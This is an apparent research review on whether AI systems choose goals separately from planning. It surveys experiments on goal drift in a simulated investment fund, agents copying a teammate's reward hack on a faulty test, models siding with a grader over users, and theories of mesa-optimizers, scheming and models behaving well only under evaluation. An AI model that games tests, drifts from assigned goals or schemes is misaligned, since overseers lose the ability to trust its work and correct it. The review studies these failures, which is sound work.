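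Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated the two possibilities by replacing a model's activity at the line break with its activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. This made Google's Gemma-3-27B produce the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect on any other model they tested, including one with 70 billion parameters, even though the activity there contained information about the coming rhyme. Those models kept relying on the last word of the first line as they wrote. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) likewise finds little planning of couplets in the Qwen-3 family, although the larger Qwen-3 models rhyme more than half the time.

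*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard: a model plans only if the same internal representation helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases, such as writing "an" because "accountant" is coming. In couplets, models often identify a rhyme early but seldom plan far ahead. The carrot poem therefore clearly shows what one model can do, but it isn't representative of how most models rhyme.

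### A goal the model keeps rereading

Longer tasks require a model to keep to a goal for hundreds of words. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (*Goal Encoding in LLMs*, 2026) studied this by asking a coding model to write programs with two to four steps, such as checking a list for palindromes and then counting its items. Attention heads are the parts of the network that bring in information from earlier text, and the researchers found 122 whose output represented the next step. Before the model began to write that step, they could describe it correctly from this output more than 90% of the time.

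Sen Sharma and colleagues then copied the output from a program in one language into an unfinished program in another. On average, the model carried out the copied step about 87% of the time, using code suited to the new language. The representation therefore specifies what to do, and the model works out how, which is how Cushman and Morris propose that people divide goals from means. However, the prompt listed the steps, so the model did not have to select a goal. They also report that models of this size do not reliably persist when they meet an unexpected obstacle.

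The network's design limits how long it can carry an internal state forward from word to word. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model instead keeps rereading its instructions and compares them with what it has written to work out what remains. As this predicts, they could redirect the model mid-step by changing what its attention heads read from the instructions. If agents on longer tasks work in the same way, other text that builds up in the context could influence their goals.

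### A fund manager under pressure

*Goal drift* is a language model's gradual departure from a goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by having four models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of the context, told the model either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. No stock served both goals. In each simulated quarter, the model received emails and news that favoured the other goal, such as a complaint from a pension fund, but never an order to change course. Once it began to drift, it also received praise.

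The drift score is the share of the available money that a model puts into the right stocks without the pressure, minus the share it puts into them under pressure. A model that invests 90% correctly without pressure and 50% under it scores 0.4. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Adding that this was the model's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

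In a harder version, the model had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to low emissions. Drift grew with the length of the first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, although it had scored above 0.9 in the simpler version when its goal was profit and the prompt was weak.

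Models were worse at selling the stocks left over from the first phase than at buying the right new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely for the new goal but kept more of its old holdings the longer the first phase lasted. Such a model has arguably adopted the new goal but carried it out badly, so the scores do not measure the choice of goal alone.

To find out why longer first phases caused more drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in most cases, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. They then replaced the model's earlier replies with nonsense. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies, which suggests that models copy the pattern of their earlier replies.

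The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, since most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant. The drift measure is also flawed, because a model that copies nonsense can't buy or sell anything and so gets a high score without having returned to the old goal.

Training had probably rewarded both sides of this conflict. Developers train models to follow instructions, but the emails worked best when they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, which developers also reward. Past reward might therefore explain what the models did, although the experiment measured only behaviour. The models adjusted their means from quarter to quarter, since prices changed and they had to decide what to buy, but the simulation did not block a model's usual way of pursuing its goal.

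### Inheriting another model's drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test on newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given a firm prompt and a profit goal, these models showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters, while the older GPT-4o mini still drifted.

The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted from its assigned goal, with its whole history in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction. Versions that reasoned in writing before acting resisted the drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. This is stronger evidence for pattern-matching than the nonsense replies were, because the inherited actions were meaningful and the models that copied them had kept to the goal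 when they started from scratch.

Some apparent drift came from uncertainty about the instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt made clear that the budget included stocks the fund already held. Drift also varied with the setting. Most models recovered from an inherited history in a simulated emergency room, where they had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones despite pressure to put the sickest first. Qwen3-235B was among the models most prone to inherit drift, even though it usually obeyed the system prompt when a user directly contradicted it, so a failure to put the system prompt first does not fully explain drift.

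### Cheating after a teammate cheats

Agents that work in teams see one another's actions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested such agents on programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by returning the expected wrong answer for that test's input.

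Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected otherwise. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Agents working on the same problem may each be tempted to cheat without influencing one another, so Vaid also planted a cheat in the record and varied the information around it. The results below come from several experiments with one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

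| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record, with nothing said about acceptance | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| No record, but a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A cheat, with no label and no such statement | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| A cheat labelled accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
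| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 59 of 172 (34%) |

A single accepted cheat also raised the cheating rate in two other models, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where its context included an accepted cheat.

Vaid found that every agent that cheated in the first experiment wrote original code, so the agents passed on more than text to copy. Because honest work cannot pass the faulty test, an agent set on passing has to find another way. In this respect, the cheating agents resemble Singer's rats, which had to find a new way to get cocaine each day.

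The behaviour carried over to new problems with an empty record. On these, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the increase depended on the earlier conversation. Because the models' internal settings stayed fixed, the experiment shows how context can activate a tendency, but not how a lasting goal habit could form.

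Cheating also spread through simulated networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But the spread depended heavily on the task, and on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Without training records, nobody can confidently say that the model's training had never covered the choice of goal that led it to cheat. A model rewarded for passing tests might have learned to make passing its goal. A model trained to report faulty tests would have learned the opposite, and Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 behaved so differently.

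### Did the agents infer what was wanted?

A new employee who sees colleagues break a written rule and management approve their work may reasonably conclude that nobody enforces the rule. The agents may have drawn the same conclusion. If so, they chose their goal by judging what the people in charge want, which is closer to planning than to habit.

Several of Vaid's results support this. The statement about acceptance made many agents cheat even when they had no cheat to imitate, and agents often cited acceptance in their written reasoning. After a teammate's warning, 82% of agents still cheated if the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if there was no label. In a small open model, a cheat labelled as accepted moved internal activity about halfway from its state when working alone to its state when told that cheating was allowed, while an unlabelled cheat moved it about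 a third of the way.

Yet inferred permission can't easily explain why a third of the agents cheated after a reviewer had rejected the cheat, or why two thirds did so after an audit. Those agents had a written rule, a negative verdict and an honest alternative. Vaid suggests that the record also gives agents a working example of code written to suit the faulty test, which they might not have thought of themselves. Showing lone agents a cheat as an anonymous snippet raised the number that cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. This fits Vaid's explanation, but the effect is far too small to account for all the copying.

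Permission and method probably both contributed. Even if agents were trying to infer what was wanted, many inferred it wrongly, since the instructions prohibited exactly what they did. Inference about what was wanted is a more persuasive explanation for goal drift, where the messages came from stakeholders whose views a fund manager might properly consider. It fits the inherited histories less well, since GPT-4o mini's past trades are weak evidence of what the fund's owners want.

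### Telling a model that a goal no longer matters

Menon and colleagues ran the closest equivalent of an outcome devaluation test for language models. A model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, but the version of Sonnet that reasoned first usually succeeded.

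The failures look like goal perseveration, but the researchers changed the prompt without announcing it. A model reading the context from the start would find an instruction to cut emissions, followed by 15 quarters in which it had apparently pursued profit. Menon and colleagues cannot tell whether the models overlooked the new instruction or deliberately gave more weight to the history. The test also replaced one goal with another, so it doesn't show what a model would do if told only that profit no longer mattered.

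Vaid's audit note comes closer in one way, because agents learned from it that the acceptance had been withdrawn and the cheating teammate penalised. Cheating fell from 96% to 68%, so the agents were partly sensitive to the change. But cheating would still get their code through the visible tests, so an agent whose only goal was to pass them had no reason to stop.

Insensitivity to value can also have a simpler cause than habit. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave six models records of earlier attempts and the reward each had earned. The models improved with more records, but reversing, randomising or removing the rewards made almost no difference. A model that never relied on the rewards will behave the same way when they change, even if it has formed no habit. Shuffled or corrupted records of the attempts worked as well as real ones, so the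 models were not simply imitating successful attempts either. Vaid's agents responded much more to the labels in their record, perhaps because they could infer something about the rules, as well as the outcome, from "accepted".

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a proper devaluation experiment but have not run it. They would train two identical copies of an agent to earn rewards by responding to cues, one briefly and one at length. They would then make one outcome worthless, either by telling the agent or by setting the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase, and test both copies without feedback. If long training creates habits, only the copy trained at length should keep responding for the worthless outcome.

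Unlike rats, language models are trained on text that describes habits and devaluation experiments, so a model might keep responding because the subjects in such text usually do. Schulz and Scheuber would therefore add a third copy that is given a description of the training but does not undergo it. If this copy behaves the same way, the result does not distinguish a habit from a continuation of familiar text. They also point out that a simple task can be solved in many ways, so behaviour alone reveals little. Where possible, they would switch off the pathway that links cues directly to responses and check whether the agent became sensitive to the outcome's value again.

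Their design would detect a habit of responding, but detecting a habit of goal selection would also require changing the means. In the fund simulation, researchers could train an agent to pursue profit, tell it that profit no longer matters, and replace its trading tools with unfamiliar ones. An agent with a habit of responding should try to use the old tools, while an agent with a habit of selecting profit should learn the new tools and keep making money. Researchers could give the same message and tools to a copy without the profit training to see how much of that behaviour came from the training.

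## The argument from the human hybrid to AI systems

Until someone runs a devaluation test of that kind, the case for expecting AI systems to choose goals as people may do, separately from planning, rests mainly on an argument with four premises:

1. Choosing a goal and planning how to reach it can be distinct processes.
2. In a trained system, context may trigger the choice of goal, and training shapes that choice only in the situations it happened to cover.
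3. Planning skill carries over to new situations more reliably than the choice of goal does.
4. Planning takes its goal as given, and so does not correct it.

If all four premises are true, a system can plan well toward a goal that was never evaluated, either in training or in the system's own deliberation. One clear example would show that this can happen, but how much it matters depends on how widely each premise holds in capable systems.

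### Premise 1: choosing and planning are distinct

The best evidence that an agent can select a goal by habit and still plan deliberately how to reach it comes from people. In the four-action task, a reward changed which colour participants aimed for, but they still worked out correctly which action led to that colour.

However, past goals and rewards have only modest effects on people. Ballard's participants were only a few percentage points more accurate on the well-paid rule, and perseveration explained little of what Sharp's participants chose. A trained system with the same structure might therefore go only slightly wrong. But people also seem to plan their goals some of the time, which may keep the effects small. That check could be weaker or stronger in an AI system, so the human figures are a poor guide to how far wrong the system would go.

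Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe how a network could acquire a goal of its own. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search. Training is an optimizer because it searches for network settings that do well on the objective the programmers specify, called the base objective. Training may produce a mesa-optimizer, a network that is itself an optimizer. The programmers don't specify the objective this network uses in its search, called the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to produce good results in training.

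This account separates the goal from the planning but does not require a process for choosing the goal. A mesa-objective could be the same in every situation, whereas a person who selects goals by habit picks one each time. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a mesa-optimizer as a network that runs a certain kind of algorithm, and warn against imagining it as a smaller agent inside the network.

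A network trained as a whole may have no separate selector. Fabien Roger raises a similar doubt about shard theory, a 2022 proposal that values are many separate influences on decisions, each triggered by context. Roger compares it to AlphaGo, a Go-playing program in which one part proposes moves and another estimates how good a position is. A single network for estimating value would learn to respond to context anyway, so describing it as many small influences may not add any new predictions.

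Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, avoid the problem by treating motivations as a way to describe what an AI does, without claiming that anything inside it corresponds to them. Their definition fits any AI, because one can always attribute to it a separate motive in each context for whatever it does there. That makes the definition useful for prediction, but it does not help establish that choosing goals is distinct from planning how to achieve them.

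Evidence for distinct processes has to come from inside the system. The most relevant experiments so far changed a network's destination, or its next step, and left it able to work out the rest. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that probes could recover both the location of the goal and a planned series of moves from a language model navigating a grid. But the researchers had given the model that goal, so it did not have to select one. Bush and colleagues think the Sokoban agent extends several plans in parallel, in which case its choice of target may even result from the planning.

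The premise is therefore true of people, plausible for some networks and doubtful as a general rule. A network without a separate selector could still pursue the wrong goal in a new situation, but engineers could not expect to fix its choice of goal without also changing its planning.

### Premise 2: training shapes the choice only where it covers it

Shard theory gives the fullest account of how context could come to trigger goals. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, reports that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner think reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. Suppose a man decides to spend the evening with a friend, and the friend smiles at one of his jokes. The smile activates his brain's reward system, which makes him more likely to think of seeing friends or telling jokes in similar situations. Pope and Turner call the resulting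 influence on his decisions a shard.

In 2022 Turner also argued that reward is not the optimization target: an agent trained with reward need not come to pursue reward. When people reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, its network is probably processing information about rubbish, so the reward strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and pick it up, even if the robot has not represented the reward at all.

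If this is right, training may not settle which goal an agent learns. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns 1 point for reaching a door, in mazes where every door is red. An agent that aimed for red things would earn just as much in these mazes, as running to the end of the level earned as much as seeking the coin when agents were trained on CoinRun. In a maze with a blue door and a red object that is not a door, the agent might go to either.

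Shard theorists do not necessarily draw a pessimistic conclusion from this. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* reproduces a list of nine theses that LawrenceC, a critic of the theory, attributes to it. One is that agents are well modelled as collections of influences triggered by context. Others are that people can reliably shape an agent's final values by changing when they reward it, and that goal misgeneralization is not a problem for AI alignment. A person can therefore accept that context triggers goals and still expect good training to produce good ones.

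Mallen and Shlegeris think about the problem in terms of selection. A cognitive pattern, in their model, is any computation in the AI that influences its actions, such as one that makes a robot reach for rubbish when it sees some. A pattern gains influence if the actions it favours lead training to strengthen it. They describe three kinds of motivation that training would favour equally:

| Motivation | What the AI wants | Why training strengthens it |
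|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Reward, or something else close to what gets it selected | It does whatever training rewards |
| Scheming | Something that it can get only after training, such as long-term power | It earns reward so that it will keep its influence |
| A kludge | Many narrower things, such as passing tests or pleasing a user | Together, these things bring high reward |

A kludge fits the premise best. Each of its motives needs to correlate with reward only in the situations that activate it. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model, made by Anthropic researchers, that cares about cheating its way to reward in coding tasks but behaves well in chat.

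They also give a reason to expect a more unified motive. A set of narrow motives does badly whenever training introduces a task that none of them covers. If the AI can tell what would be rewarded on that task, training will strengthen any general motive to do what is rewarded. A company that uses five kinds of reward might get a model with five narrow motives, but one that uses thousands is more likely to get a model that seeks reward, or something close to it. Such a model would have a goal even in situations that training had never covered.

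*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports evidence for a general motive of this kind. Normally, a model that aims to satisfy the grader (the program or model that scores its work) behaves just like one that aims to do the task as intended, because the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To distinguish the two motives, the researchers trained models on synthetic documents that led them to believe the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. They then measured whose preferences the models followed.

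They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities training run with no safety training. These versions often sided with the grader on coding and alignment tasks, and tended to do so more as training went on. They also tested gpt-oss-120b before and after training it to cheat for reward. The average shift in its behaviour toward the grader's preference rose from 33% to 86%.

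The new beliefs changed what the models did, so a fixed habit of performing certain actions cannot explain the result. The models seem to have pursued the grader's approval by whatever means they believed would work. This poses a problem for a simple version of Turner's argument, though it does not show that the models valued the reward signal for its own sake. A language model has usually learned about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so this training can strengthen thoughts about reward that a robot learning from scratch would not have.

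Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models' misalignment as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking. If that trend continues, the premise will become less true as models improve, although the goal that replaces today's incoherent mix may be no better.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a different account of how language models choose goals in unfamiliar situations. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters by predicting a vast amount of text. Later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. In a situation that the later training never covered, the model would do roughly what the Assistant would do. Its choice of goal would then come from the character that training shaped, rather than from chance or from reward in similar situations, though training would never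 have tested that choice.

Shard theory's account of people has a comparable gap. ErisApprentice (2024) points out in *Shard Theory* that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning but leaves out top-down influences, which may make human value learning less local. For example, someone who decides to live more healthily may change what they do at work, at home and on holiday without separate rewards in each place. The premise is most secure for agents trained on a single game, which have no stock of characters to draw on and little reason to form general principles.

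### Premise 3: skill carries over better than goals

Hubinger and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a system's capabilities might generalize while its objective did not. There is reason to expect this in an agent that can observe the results of its actions. If it misjudges a route, it runs into a wall and can try another way, but if it has the wrong goal, it arrives where it was heading and sees no sign that anything is wrong.

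The CoinRun agent is a good example of an agent keeping its skill while losing the right goal, but cases like it can't show how often this happens. Goal misgeneralization excludes incompetence by definition, so the collection of examples leaves out agents that lose both their skill and their goal in a new environment, and agents that keep the right goal but can no longer reach it.

The alchemy game allows a less selective comparison, because Molinaro and colleagues measured the choice of potion and the ability to brew it separately. They ran each of five language models through the game 50 times, then changed its wording but not its structure. In one version, the potions became acrobatic moves and the ingredients became actions such as "arch" and "tuck". In another, everything had an invented name, such as "dax" or "blicket". The differences between the models' and people's choices of goals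 persisted in both versions. The only meaningful change was in skill. Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned much better with the acrobatic moves, but not with the invented words.

That is the opposite of what the premise predicts. The change of wording was a mild test, since the six goals and the rules stayed the same. In a harder test of skill at the end of the game, players had to make two new potions whose recipes they could infer from the others. People succeeded on 64% of attempts at the potions they had practised and 15% of attempts at the new ones, and most models did worse than people on both. So planning skill does not always transfer quickly either.

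*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the post by Mallen and Shlegeris, gives a further reason for doubt. An AI that wants reward in general has an incentive to find new ways of getting it as its abilities grow. But an AI that cheats because of a kludge of narrow motives, each tuned to its training, is unlikely to pursue highly unfamiliar strategies competently. This creates a tension between the premises, because a system with more fragmented goals is more likely to pick a strange one in a new situation but may be less likely to pursue it well.

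Narrow goals are compatible with general planning, despite the tension between them. A general planner could serve many narrow goals, much as a person with a map can find a gym, a dentist or a bar. But the argument requires systems that combine the two, and evidence of narrow goals in one system and general planning in another does not show that such systems exist.

### Premise 4: planning does not correct its goal

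In Cushman and Morris's formal account, this premise is true by construction, because reward plays no part in planning the means. But people can also use planning to veto options that come to mind, rejecting goals that don't suit the occasion.

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a chain of thought before they act or answer, so they could do the same by using it to evaluate whether a goal is worth pursuing. In the drift experiments, the reasoning versions resisted inherited drift better. Whether this rebuts the premise depends on whether the written reasoning determines the model's decision or only justifies one already made.

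Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied this in two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a search function, or respond without one. Before a model wrote its first word of reasoning, a simple probe could usually predict the choice from the model's internal activity. The probe scored above 0.9 for both models on both sets of problems, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Its early prediction also matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

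They then steered the models toward or away from calling a tool by adding or subtracting the average difference in activity between cases with and without a tool call. In one example, a user asked to hear "Baby Shark" when the only available tool could only set the volume. The unedited Qwen model explained that it could not play music. After the edit, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. AI judges found that when the edit changed a decision, the reasoning often rationalised the change.

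Reasoning made Qwen easier to push, as these results for the strongest edit show:

| Problems and direction of the push | Decisions changed with reasoning | Decisions changed without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| When2Call, away from using a tool | 49% | 18% |
| When2Call, toward using a tool | 62% | 29% |
| BFCL, away from using a tool | 26% | 20% |
| BFCL, toward using a tool | 53% | 27% |

An edit based on an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect was specific to the choice about tools. Still, the experiment does not quite show that the decision precedes the reasoning. The researchers kept applying the edit while the model was writing, so it could have distorted each step of the reasoning as well as the starting point, and a longer chain of thought would give it more steps to distort. The probe may also have detected that a request was easy to answer with the available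 tools, which would predict the decision even if the model had not yet made it.

*Why2Speak* (2026) found a different pattern in a model that had to decide whether to intervene or hold back. When the model answered directly, a probe could predict its decision almost perfectly before the model wrote anything (a score of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a prediction from the text alone). When the model reasoned first, the probe predicted the decision little better than the text did for most of the chain of thought, then improved sharply at the end, to 0.976. Early in the reasoning, the model's activity mainly represented what kind of gap in knowledge it faced. When the model reasoned first, then, the decision seems to have formed during the reasoning.

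*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) failed to find early answers in a 7-billion-parameter model answering multiple-choice questions. Just before the model first mentioned an option that it would later reject, a probe identified that option 79% of the time but the final answer only 30% of the time, no better than chance. A probe that seems to detect a decision may therefore be detecting what the model is about to write. But one of the paper's control tests failed, and its probe was given less of the text than probes in earlier work, so the result is only a reason to be cautious about such probes.

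Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced an answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Chen and others in which reasoning models that used hints mentioned them only 25–39% of the time. So approval of a goal in a chain of thought is weak evidence that the model examined the goal.

These experiments all concern a single action or answer. The alchemy game comes closer to the premise, because Molinaro and colleagues asked three of the models to think step by step before each choice, including the choice of potion. All three became better at brewing than people were. GPT-5 chose potions much as before, and Qwen3 32B only stopped preferring potions near the end of the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro did change, repeating the same potion less often than people did, perhaps because it found the recipes sooner and had time to practise them all. Deliberation improved the means more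 reliably than the goals, as the premise predicts, though none of these models had a strong reason to reconsider which potion to make.

More capable systems may reflect on their goals more thoroughly. The follow-up on the behavioral selection model concedes that the original left out reflection and deliberation, which might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. A reply in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* argues that shard theory describes current language models fairly well, but greater intelligence and reflection will, by default, make their goals more coherent. The system might then pursue whichever goal, or collection of goals, wins a complicated competition.

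A system that reflected in this way would have evaluated its goal, but only by standards it already had, and those come from the same training. An AI with one stray goal and many good ones might notice the conflict and drop the stray one. But if it resolved the conflict in favour of the stray goal, reflection would spread that goal to situations where it previously had no influence. Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution as an analogy. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but deliberation does not lead all their descendants to adopt that objective. Some decide, often after much thought, not to have children.

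### Testing and training the choice of goal

If the argument holds even for some systems, a high score on assigned tasks is weak evidence of which goals a system will choose, so developers would need to test goal selection separately. In the alchemy game, for example, GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people while they could choose their potions, partly because they repeated what they could already do. They then did much worse in a surprise test that covered every potion.

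Researchers have started to build more general tests of what a system tends to do, rather than what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measures four such propensities, including risk aversion and a readiness to give opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these propensities predicted differences in performance. The paper's model gives each task a lower and an upper limit, because a tendency can be too weak or too strong. For example, some caution helps an investor, but too much prevents them from buying anything. These propensities are broad traits rather than goals, but the same approach could measure how readily a system adopts a particular goal.

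A second kind of test keeps the task the same and varies the context, to see whether irrelevant details influence the choice of goal. Molinaro and colleagues reworded their game and found that most of the models favoured the first potion listed, which people did not. Vaid changed the label on a teammate's cheat. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes using system prompts to push a model along a seven-point scale for each propensity, from −3 to +3, and measuring how its responses change.

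Such tests still allow more than one explanation, because different motives can produce the same behaviour. *From personas to intentions* therefore recommends combining evidence from inside the model with interventions under which rival motives would lead to different behaviour. The experiment that changed models' beliefs about the grader is a good example. Mallen and Shlegeris describe another, the "honest test", in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that wants reward should accept, while one that wants to keep its influence should refuse, because accepting would give developers a reason to retrain it.

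Developers could also train systems to choose the right goal, as well as to reach it. In games, this means including levels where pursuing the intended goal leads to a different place from pursuing its likely substitutes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* found that only a few such levels may be needed if training concentrates on them. In one game, the cheese was in the corner in all but 1% of the levels. Agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned to pursue the cheese, because these methods selected the unusual levels much more often than chance would. The benefit is not automatic, since one way of estimating regret failed to favour the informative levels in the keys-and-chests game.

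This is harder with language models, because nobody can list all the goals that a conversation might trigger. But companies already train models on what to aim for. A commenter on the post by Mallen and Shlegeris points to Anthropic's character training, in which a model helps write its own training data, and to OpenAI's attempt to teach models a written specification of how to behave. The commenter considers this the most promising approach available. The equivalent of moving the cheese would require pairs of equally easy tasks that serve different goals, with reward for choosing the right one, and neither method quite does this.

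Training a model's choice of goal can also make tests of that choice less reliable. Mallen and Shlegeris warn that if developers train against situations too similar to their evaluations, a model may learn to behave well only when it is being evaluated. They think this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Keeping some tests out of training reduces this risk but does not remove it, because repeatedly revising a model until it passes still selects for models that pass, including any that chose their goal to suit the test.
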